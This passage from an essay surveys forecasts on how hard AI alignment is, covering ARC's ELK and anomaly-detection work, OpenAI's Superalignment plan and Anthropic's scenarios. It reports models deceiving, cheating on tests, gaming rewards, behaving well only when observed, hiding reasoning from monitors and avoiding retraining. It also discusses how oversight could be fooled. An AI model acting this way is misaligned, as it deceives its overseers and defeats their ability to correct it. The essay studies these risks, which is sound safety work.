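- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers in training, because people judge every training example correctly. Their answers differ once the AI does something people can't follow. If a thief has taken the diamond and rigged the camera, and the question is whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Harder training examples don't help, because people would label some of them wrongly, and training would then favour the human simulator, which copies their mistakes.

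ARC restricted the problem to questions with a clear answer. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report with Christiano and Mark Xu, explained in the discussion of ARC's announcement that the thief may use technology beyond human understanding, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone.

### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC's researchers work on ELK by playing both sides of a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which that training could produce a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer, even though the predictor has the right information. The situation doesn't have to be likely. Unless the builder can find a flaw in the breaker's scenario, the proposal fails and the builder needs a new one.

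In one proposal, the builder has a person operate the vault by hand, try to fool a second person who watches the footage, and then answer the training questions truthfully. Suppose people could find a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. The watcher thinks of three others, sees no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. The direct translator gets this example right but a reporter that simulates the watcher does not, so training now favours honesty.

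The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough watcher, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter scores as well as the direct translator in training, because the operator can use only tricks that people can think of. Later, the AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. Even the most thorough watcher would notice nothing, so the reporter says that the diamond is safe, and the proposal fails.

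The builder next proposes teaching people about transistors. AI assistants would do science and explain the results, so that the operator could use more advanced tricks. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that debate or amplification could make these assistants completely honest. The breaker replies that gradient descent may find useful knowledge far more efficiently than anything resembling science can. For example, an AI that explains why a protein folds as it does might cost much more to train than one that only predicts its shape. ARC wants a solution that adds only a little to the cost of training the AI, and within that limit people might never learn what the AI knows.

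The builder can also change what training rewards, for example by penalising complexity. This might favour a direct translator, which needs only something like a dictionary, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people think. But the predictor could be so large, and its concepts so unlike human ones, that the dictionary would be longer than the model of a person. None of the proposals in the report worked in the worst case.

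ARC set this standard because it feared a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. Testing ideas on paper is also much faster than running experiments. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) praises the game because ARC's researchers quickly learn that a particular idea has failed, whereas alignment theorists can easily spend years writing down insights that only seem important.

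The disadvantage of studying the worst case is that a counterexample shows only that a method can fail. People optimistic about alignment in practice may be right that a reporter trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly. If ARC never solves ELK in the worst case, that will be weak evidence against methods that only have to work on the AI systems people build.

### What Christiano's 50% referred to

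In *AMA* (2021), a public question session held about seven months before the ELK report, Christiano was asked which of his beliefs few people around him shared. He picked the view that researchers might find a method of aligning powerful AI that, on paper, seems certain to succeed. He put the odds of finding one at 50-50, and thought most people in his community considered it unlikely. He was also asked how many more ideas, each about as big as inferring human values from behaviour, the field needed to build human-level AI safely. His median was 10 to 20, with a significant chance of zero and a significant chance of a very high number.

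The ELK report gives two further estimates from Christiano and notes that its authors disagreed. He gave "perhaps a 50% chance" that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance that within a year ARC would see major progress that qualitatively changed its picture of the problem. The authors together said they were optimistic about a weaker result by the end of 2022, either significant progress towards a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

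The 50% is the probability that a solution exists, regardless of who finds it or when. ARC's own chance of success could be much lower. If ARC had a one-in-five chance of finding a solution in time, given that one exists, its overall chance would be 10%.

A solution would still have been very valuable. ARC had a rough plan for building a reward that people would be happy for a powerful AI to maximise, and believed that much of the plan's difficulty lay in ELK. ARC also thought the ideas from ELK would help with AI that behaves well in training but seeks power later.

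Their optimism came largely from how the game had gone. At first they suspected that no training method could favour the direct translator. By the time they published, several ideas seemed to handle the simplest form of that objection, and they no longer knew whether there was any fundamental obstacle. But most of the report is about matching an AI's concepts to human ones, and they could not tell whether this was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

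In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered outsiders $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample described so far. ARC reported that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win even if a new counterexample would defeat it, so the prizes show that there were many unexplored ideas, not that anyone was close to a solution.

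The deadline for Christiano's 25% forecast passed in December 2022. ARC had changed its approach by then, but the report gave no criteria for "major progress", so it is hard to say whether the change counted. A later reviewer of the announcement believed ELK was still an open problem.

### From honest answers to explanations

ARC's new approach began with a paper called *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If someone has no reason to think two events are related, the natural estimate of the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. They should revise that estimate if they notice a connection. Mathematicians routinely reason this way without being able to prove that their estimates are right. ARC wanted precise rules for such reasoning so that it could apply them to neural networks.

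Patel interviewed Christiano about this work in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023). Christiano described an explanation as an argument that works step by step from a network's internal numbers to what the network does. For example, many language models continue repeated patterns, so after "A B" appears in a text, a second "A" leads them to predict "B". In principle, somebody could prove from the model's numbers that it does this a certain share of the time. Such proofs are hopelessly difficult for interesting networks, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) relaxes the standard of proof but keeps the step-by-step structure. ARC has described this research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended.

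People would not have to understand the explanations. Christiano expected an explanation to be about as large as the model, with perhaps a trillion numbers that a computer would fill in. He hoped computers could search for explanations while training the model, using similar methods.

The first use he had in mind was mechanistic anomaly detection, or noticing when a model does something for an unusual reason. Suppose a model harms no one in training, but only because it detects that people are watching. An explanation of its good behaviour has to include that fact, though only as a numerical pattern. If the pattern changes after deployment, the explanation no longer holds, and a monitor can raise the alarm before the model does any harm.

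In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because a diamond is in front of it. When a thief rigs the camera, the predictor forecasts the same picture for a different reason. A detector could flag the difference without translating any of the predictor's concepts into human ones, so ARC would no longer have to find a training method that favors the direct translator.

Every new situation is unusual in some way, so a detector that flagged anything unusual would be useless. Christiano answered that an explanation identifies the few features a behaviour depends on, so the detector can ignore changes in anything else. Patel asked whether a clever model could disguise its thoughts. Christiano replied that if the model ever checks whether it is in training, that check is part of the real reason for its behaviour, and a good explanation would have to include it.

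When Patel asked for the odds, Christiano gave a 10–20% chance (printed as "1020 percent" in the automatic transcript) of what he called the best case, in which the explanations accurately reflect reality and work for every application ARC had in mind. He thought useful partial results were more likely but gave no number. He called the project "crazily ambitious" and thought that if it failed, the most likely reason would be that ARC's requirements for an explanation were incoherent or impossibly hard to meet.

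### Competing with sampling

ARC's work on explanations also led it to low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model will do something too rare to show up in tests. A developer may see no disaster in a million test runs, but a widely used model may be used in trillions of situations.

ARC's example is an event that needs three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability that all three hold at once is

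10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Somebody who only runs the model and counts would need about 10¹⁸ trials to expect to see the event once, which would take over 30,000 years at a million trials per second. For a very rare event with probability *p*, the typical relative error after *n* trials is about 1/√(*np*), so getting within 10% would take about 10²⁰ trials. Somebody who understood the model well enough to see the three conditions could instead estimate the probability by multiplying three numbers.

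Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the conditions are independent. If one hidden cause triggers all three, the event could happen once in a million runs, a trillion times more often than the simple estimate. A useful method therefore has to find the connections that matter inside the model, which is why ARC needs explanations.

ARC turned this idea into a general goal called the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures that any neural network's behaviour can be estimated from its internal structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. This is a much clearer target than "a good explanation", because researchers can compare the two estimates on real networks. A single network on which sampling is always more accurate would refute the principle. But even if the principle is true, ARC still has to find the explanations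 that such estimates depend on.

Eric Neyman's progress update *Competing with sampling* appeared in November 2025. One researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote on its website that ARC's theoretical progress that year was the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022. The site also introduced a sequence of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about ARC's overall vision and several obstacles to it. Current researchers can judge well whether the work is speeding up, but people who lose faith in an agenda are more likely to leave it, so a former researcher's doubts are worth considering. Fast progress is also compatible with serious obstacles, since a group can prove theorems faster than ever and still be far from its final goal.

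### "Returning to ARC"

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he had come back to run the organisation. He defended its work as the most promising single backup plan in case more conventional alignment methods fail.

He guessed there was a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. Some researchers adjust training so that models pick up good habits, but he thinks very capable models may learn to do whatever is rewarded, however developers set up the training. Others try to monitor models and block harmful actions, which stops working once people can't recognise a harmful action even when somebody points it out. A third group tries to detect misalignment, but a company that detects it may have no way to fix it.

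Some readers found the figure confusing, because Christiano had also written that current AI systems are not aligned. One doubted that any method in use had a chance of working on superhuman AI. Christiano explained that "break down" meant nobody could use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. In the other 70–80% of cases, the methods could work in principle, but he thinks companies may apply them badly and lose control anyway. If existing methods do break down, somebody may still find a replacement in time. His probability of an AI takeover was similar, which he called a bit of a coincidence.

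He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. To meet those goals, ARC would need methods that automatically and efficiently find explanations of models trained on real-world data. The explanations would have to give good estimates of a model's behaviour, including in cases where sampling is hopeless.

Christiano described two bets behind the plan. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he considered very likely. Physicists and mathematicians who get a surprising result from a calculation nearly always explain it eventually, and ARC assumed that neural networks differ only in being much more complicated. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. People have found and explained thousands of mathematical patterns by hand,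 so he hoped that gradient descent could explain what gradient descent has found. He gave this second bet less than a 50% chance.

The second bet goes against the common intuition that training a network is easier than explaining why it works. Christiano acknowledged this intuition in his 2023 interview with Patel, but said that programmers usually find writing a piece of code about as hard as seeing why it is correct. Machine learning looks like an exception, since developers train networks every day that nobody can explain. ARC hopes this is because nobody has yet set up the right search for explanations.

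Real-world data is another difficulty. If a model correctly predicts that January will be colder in Oslo than in Rome, its parameters can explain why it makes the prediction but not why the prediction is right, because that depends on the weather. ARC therefore needs a way to separate what a model has learned about the world from the machinery it uses to reason. When a reader asked about the research, ARC said it could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks. It said that explaining its collection of tiny test models, one of which has 432 parameters, would be a huge milestone.

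Christiano also estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce takeover risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%. This is a relative reduction of 2%, or 0.4 percentage points. The number is small partly because ARC will probably fail, and partly because it measures only the difference ARC's work makes. If success would halve the risk, from 20% to 10%, ARC's work would have to raise the chance of success by four percentage points to reduce the risk by 0.4 points. Christiano considers this an exceptional opportunity. He argues that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would pay off and greatly reduce the risk.

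### Have the odds fallen?

| Date | Christiano's figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 50-50 | It is possible to develop an alignment algorithm that looks on paper as if it should work |
| December 2021 | Perhaps 50% | It is possible to solve ELK in the worst case |
| December 2021 | 25% | Major progress on ELK within a year that changes ARC's picture of it |
| October 2023 | 10–20% | ARC's explanations work for every application it has in mind |
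| 2026 | Less than 50% | Explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding it |
| 2026 | About 10% | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI |

Christiano's 2021 figures, including the 50%, are estimates of the chance that a solution exists. His 10% figure five years later is the chance that ARC reaches a different goal by a deadline. He could have held both views at once, so the difference doesn't show that his confidence fell.

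The figures from 2023 and 2026 are more comparable because both concern the full success of ARC's work on explanations. But the 10% has a deadline and a more exact definition of success, so the small difference may not reflect a loss of confidence. ARC's faster progress in 2025 should have raised the odds, while less time before superhuman AI should have lowered them. In 2021, Christiano's median date for AI that doubles the world economy every four years was 2065. By 2026, he suspected that the remaining changes on the way to broadly superhuman AI would be no bigger than those of the past ten years. He did not say how much either factor had affected his estimate.

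All of these estimates come from one person, Christiano, but they are unusually informative because he said each time what he was estimating. In 2026 he also said when ARC might learn that it was wrong, which he had not done with his 50% estimate for worst-case ELK. He thinks that if ARC's current bet is wrong, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which means by late 2027 at the latest.

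## OpenAI's four-year target and automated alignment research, 2022–2026

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who had been OpenAI's head of alignment since 2021, proposed building an AI system about as good at alignment research as its makers and safe enough for them to rely on. He called this a minimal viable product for alignment. Many copies of it could then work on aligning the next, smarter system, so he thought people could aim for this smaller goal instead of working out for themselves how to align a superintelligence. He acknowledged that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than it sped up alignment research.

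Leike (2022) defended the plan that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* and went through his reasons again in a July 2023 interview with AXRP. He saw language models as good news because they learn from text what people care about and anyone can instruct them in plain words. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had also worked far better than he expected. In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred a model trained this way to one 100 times its size trained without it. He did not expect the method to work on superintelligence, but he took the success of this first serious attempt at alignment as a sign that the problem was easier than he had thought, since he would have concluded it was harder if the attempt had failed.

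He also thought that researchers could measure their progress and improve by trial and error, and that language models suit research tasks that consist of reading and writing text. He believed that judging alignment research is easier than doing it, just as choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one. The plan depends heavily on this last claim, because people who can't tell good alignment research from bad have no reliable way to train an automated researcher or check its work.

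### The four-year target

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team and wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". The team planned to train an automated researcher, using other AI systems to help judge its work. It would then check the researcher with methods not used in training, such as searching the model's internals for signs of deception. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into a building without doing any harm.

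He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If people do only 1% of the work, the same staff can get through 100 times as much, provided there are enough chips to run the AI researchers. That is why the team needed so much computing power.

Leike expected automation to help alignment research more than capabilities research, because fewer people work on alignment. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, and each group gains the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers. Alignment research grows elevenfold, while capabilities research only doubles. But if AI instead makes everyone in both groups ten times as productive, the ratio between the two stays the same. The outcome depends largely on how companies divide their chips, so OpenAI's pledge of 20% was part of the plan as well as a sign of good faith.

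AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected that a system able to do alignment research must be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about misalignment, which already sounds dangerous. He asked what would be left for such a system to solve if OpenAI could already align it. Leike replied that people could give it small, separate tasks that don't require long-term goals, such as suggesting the next experiment. This would make it less capable, but it only had to be useful to its makers, not compete with other companies' products. He thought experiments should test whether dangerous or useful skills appear first.

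He also said the team should know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and should have mostly finished building it by mid-2026, leaving a year to align superintelligence. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that nobody knew how much time there would be, and that OpenAI had picked an ambitious deadline it thought it could meet. If AI progress was too slow to produce a capable enough model, the project would take longer but would also be less urgent. If the models were ready but the alignment methods were not, he said, OpenAI would have to tell the public it had missed its goal.

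### 85% and 15%

Leike told Wiblin that the plan was "pretty likely going to work". He told AXRP that he put the chance of some version of it succeeding at aligning superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market put the team's chance at about 15% at the time.

The two figures are compatible, because the market covered success within four years and Leike's estimate had no deadline. If both were right, there was a 70% chance that the plan would succeed, but only after July 2027. His wording also allowed the plan to change, which makes success more likely. He did not say how much of the 85% depended on superintelligence arriving late enough, so the figure is hard to compare with an estimate of the chance of success before superintelligence arrives.

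Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the team's co-leader, seems never to have given odds in public. His emphasis differed from Leike's. In an interview transcribed in *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, he compared controlling a superintelligence to keeping a nuclear reactor from melting down. According to Leike, Sutskever wanted to know how to draw out a model's understanding of human morality and make the model act on it, so that the model would love humanity.

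### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The team's best-known research asked whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full ability of a stronger model. People will be the weak supervisors of a superintelligence, but researchers had no superintelligence to test, so they put a small model in the place of the person. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on a task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
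2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct labels, to find out how well it can do.

If the large model simply learns to copy its supervisor, mistakes included, it does no better than the small one. It may instead treat the labels as a rough guide to the task and rely on what it already knows. The measure of this is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

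PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the large model scores 90% when it trains on correct labels. If the large model scores 81% when it trains on the small model's labels, the PGR is (81 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 70%.

In December 2023 the team reported that GPT-4, when trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, could reach roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This required a training method that favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the labels. Plain training on the labels did worse. When the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, it recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

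The result was encouraging, but a small model may not represent a person well. A superintelligence will have been trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it may predict human mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 predicted GPT-2's. It could then learn to answer as a person would, like the human simulator in ARC's vault, and its PGR would be zero. Researchers also need the correct labels to calculate PGR, and nobody has them for the questions people most want a superintelligence to answer.

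### The end of the team and the compute pledge

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, elsewhere in the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes Leike's public explanation that safety "culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that its research had become increasingly hard to do.

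Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips, although the team was using far less than 20%. Most said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. One source said the problem had existed from the start. All the sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

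It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could not have broken it after only ten months. Leike had also told Wiblin that the chips were for solving the problem, and that other teams might use many of them. But neither point explains why OpenAI turned down requests from the team it had called its main research bet.

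Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

Leike did not say he left because the plan looked less likely to work, and he continued to pursue it at Anthropic. The team's end therefore made OpenAI less likely to meet its deadline, but gave little evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher is possible.

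### Leike's case in January 2026

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike described a scare in early 2025. Companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and several of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people more than any earlier model, though Anthropic fixed most of this before release. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he later said "didn't age well".

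He changed his mind because of measurements. At Anthropic, an AI auditor puts a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and a second AI judges what the model does. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at about the same time. Some fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one type of misbehaviour to almost zero.

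Leike called the measure very imperfect. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.5 and removed a set of training data that had made the model more likely to suspect it was being tested. The final model was less suspicious and less misaligned, so Leike concluded that test awareness explained only a small part of the improvement. He could not say whether the same was true of other companies' models.

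He still considered aligning a superintelligence an unsolved problem and did not claim that these methods would solve it. He argued that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. He expected that they would be able to check its work because alignment research is their own field. He reasoned that if people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, a model as capable as they are could too. The argument is less reassuring to anyone who thinks the problem is beyond human researchers, or that too little time is left for either people or the model to solve it.

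By then Claude was writing almost all of the Anthropic alignment team's research code and had passed the brainstorming part of the team's job interview. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager willing to give up 25% must think the tools make each person at least a third more productive. That gain is far smaller than the hundredfold increase Leike had hoped for in 2023.

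He gave no new probability, but if he still had the 2023 question in mind, being more optimistic than ever would put his estimate above 85%. He also warned that AI might soon improve so fast that it would leave little time to align superintelligence.

### Errors that copies share

A reader commenting under Leike's post raised a different worry, that if copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistakes. Science is trustworthy partly because separate groups make different mistakes and catch each other's.

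Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of subtle flaw 10% of the time. Three reviewers who err independently will all miss it 0.1% of the time, but three copies of one model that share the same blind spots will all miss it 10% of the time. Leike had suggested asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times. This catches results that came from luck, but not an error that every copy makes.

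The reader added that research judgment is not a separate step that people can inspect. A model writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices, such as what to plot and which patterns to report, and nobody can check them all. The objection applies even if the models are honest, so a model that passes every test for deception could still lead a whole field astray.

### What automated researchers could do in 2026

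*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested automated researchers on ten problems that already have benchmarks, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and sharing their results. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed, which is PGR with a perfect score as the ceiling. A method that raises a score from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap.

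For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. On all seven problems the people worked on, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour each and the people $150. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from made no difference.

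The contest was uneven because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, AI finds promising methods, and people refine them.

In another experiment, closer to Leike's plan, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the same ten problems.

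The study also gives some support to the worry about shared errors. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods relied on one basic technique, and for power seeking, 95% did. Variety did not seem to affect the scores, but the AI researchers had a benchmark to correct them. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these attempts reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. But Opus 4.8 also approved the code before each run and confirmed suspected cheating afterwards, so the count would leave out any cheating it doesn't recognise.

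Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with a clear measure of success, and contrasted them with harder ones such as scalable oversight and ELK. Leike, however, lists scalable oversight among the areas where PGR already makes progress measurable. Both descriptions are fair, because researchers can hide answers they already have and measure how much of the gap a method recovers, but they can't be sure the method will work as well where nobody has the answers.

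Where there is no benchmark, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE to test how well models can pick which of two proposals for safety experiments experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before finalizing their scores, and the test includes only pairs on which they had a strong preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the verdicts 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

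A score of 60% on only 92 pairs is about 55 right answers. A model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often. Fable 5 may therefore have none of the judgment the test measures.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which experiments would help. Leike had anticipated that models might have weak judgment, and suggested that they could try many ideas and filter the results. Chen and colleagues' AI researchers worked in much this way. The approach works when a benchmark can be used to filter the results. Without one, filtering takes the same judgment that TASTE found weaker in models than in people. Anything that people have to judge limits how much faster the research can go.

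### OpenAI's view in 2026

In March, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, published *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026). He agreed with Leike that more capable models had also become better aligned, but he thought the improvement was too slow because the stakes were rising faster. Models were still dishonest at times, and they still exploited flaws in their training rewards and gave in to users who set out to trick them. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions and do not plot data.

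Barak disagreed that current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He expected progress to come from many rounds of experiments rather than one missing clever idea, and thought AI would help but would not be "a magic bullet". He also argued that people can't wait for AI to solve alignment, because companies will meanwhile give it increasingly consequential work, including making AI more capable.

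Barak thought the best news was that models showed no significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use some models to monitor others. Collusion is therefore less of a concern for now, but honest models can still miss the same problems.

By September, Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, was more alarmed. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results led him to expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly drives its own development. He considered GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that alignment might not keep up with intelligence. He saw the basic difficulty as the lack of a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, which people are unlikely to develop soon without help from more powerful AI.

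OpenAI had therefore relied mainly on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. Leike's argument also assumed that people could read and understand what an automated researcher does. They may still be able to check a finished experiment when they can no longer see why the model chose it.

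Pachocki still wanted to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment, and he listed this first among OpenAI's priorities. But he wanted companies to slow down until they agreed on safety standards. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also published an unsigned post on recursive self-improvement, acknowledging that it did not yet know how to do all of this safely.

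Neither Barak nor Pachocki gave odds or mentioned the July 2027 deadline, and OpenAI has not set a later one. OpenAI defined success as convincing the machine learning and safety community, and its chief scientist was not convinced ten months before the deadline.

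## Anthropic's three scenarios and its later statements, 2023–2026

In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), published four months before OpenAI announced its four-year target, Anthropic described three scenarios, in which aligning advanced AI is easy, hard or impossible. It did not say which it expected, explaining that its researchers found it very difficult to predict how even the next AI systems would behave and that judging the safety of later ones seemed harder still.

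| Scenario | How hard alignment is | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely sufficient, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Use its alignment work to speed up beneficial uses of AI, and perhaps help policymakers with AI's effects on society |
| Intermediate | A catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
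| Pessimistic | People cannot control a system broadly more intelligent than they are, so they must not build one | Collect evidence that safety methods cannot work, and "sound the alarm" |

The existing methods were reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which an AI system helps train a model to follow written principles. At the easy end of the intermediate scenario, Anthropic expected to make progress by refining Constitutional AI. At the hard end, it thought the most promising approach was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's calculations. Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the right response might be to halt AI progress while safety research caught up.

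Anthropic gave none of the scenarios a probability, although it thought there was a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. On the difficulty of alignment, it offered only a rule, which was to act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true until Anthropic had sufficient evidence that it was not. Someone could follow that rule whether they gave the scenario a 5% or a 60% chance.

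### Olah's scale of difficulty

In 2023, Chris Olah of Anthropic posted a sketch on Twitter that spread the three scenarios along a continuous scale of difficulty. The scale has five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo (the US Moon programme), P vs NP (a famous open problem in computer science) and impossible. Olah drew several views of where alignment falls on it and labelled one "Anthropic". Like the three scenarios, the sketch has no percentages.

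*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from March 2026, tried to estimate how far apart the marks are. Using very rough estimates from AI models, it put the work of making steam engines safe at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and all the rocketry that led to the Moon landings at about 3.5 million. Alignment had taken between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years so far, with a middle value of about 10,000. The essay's guess was that the field was 10–20% done, which would put the whole job at 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, more than steam-engine safety and far less than the rocketry.

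P vs NP is harder in a different way. Mathematicians have spent only a few thousand person-years on it, but solving it may require a new kind of idea that more money and staff can't produce. Even the steam-engine mark offers limited comfort, because steam engines that worked well kept exploding and killing people for a long time.

### Why good behaviour settles so little

Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful AI. A model that passes a hard test may have good values, or it may be behaving well only to avoid being retrained. ARC had the same problem with its two reporters, which gave identical answers in training.

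An invented example shows how much a good result should change somebody's mind. Suppose a researcher gives each scenario a probability of one third, and a new model then passes a demanding set of tests. She had expected a pass with probability 0.9 in the optimistic scenario, 0.6 in the intermediate one and 0.5 in the pessimistic one. By Bayes' theorem, she multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and divides by the total:

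- Optimistic: (1/3 × 0.9) / (2/3) = 0.45
- Intermediate: (1/3 × 0.6) / (2/3) = 0.30
- Pessimistic: (1/3 × 0.5) / (2/3) = 0.25

The pass makes her more hopeful, but her probability for the pessimistic scenario falls only from 33% to 25%. If the model had failed, the likelihoods would have been 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and her new probabilities would be 10%, 40% and 50%. With these numbers, a failure should change her probabilities more than a pass.

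More tests help only if a model can pass one and fail another. After ten independent passes, she would be 98% sure of the optimistic scenario. But a model that can fool one test can probably fool similar ones, and if it would always pass or fail all ten together, she would stay at 45%.

A developer can also weaken the evidence by acting on it. In 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog described an approach called "Bumpers," in which the developer looks for warning signs of misalignment, fixes the training whenever it finds any, and repeats this until none remain. The hypothesis, which the blog acknowledged was uncertain, is that this process will probably finish after a reasonable number of rounds and produce a model that is very likely to be aligned.

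The approach may well produce safer models, but the final pass is less informative because the developer keeps going until the model passes. If the researcher expects that pass with probability 0.98, 0.95 and 0.95 in the three scenarios, her probabilities for the scenarios become 34%, 33% and 33%. She would learn more from the number of rounds and what went wrong in each.

Anthropic proposed looking inside the model to tell the best case from the worst, which it thought was "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

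### What Anthropic's researchers wrote

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, described what a company like Anthropic would have to achieve in *The Checklist* (2024). He assumed that alignment takes real effort and gets harder as systems become more powerful, which fits the intermediate scenario.

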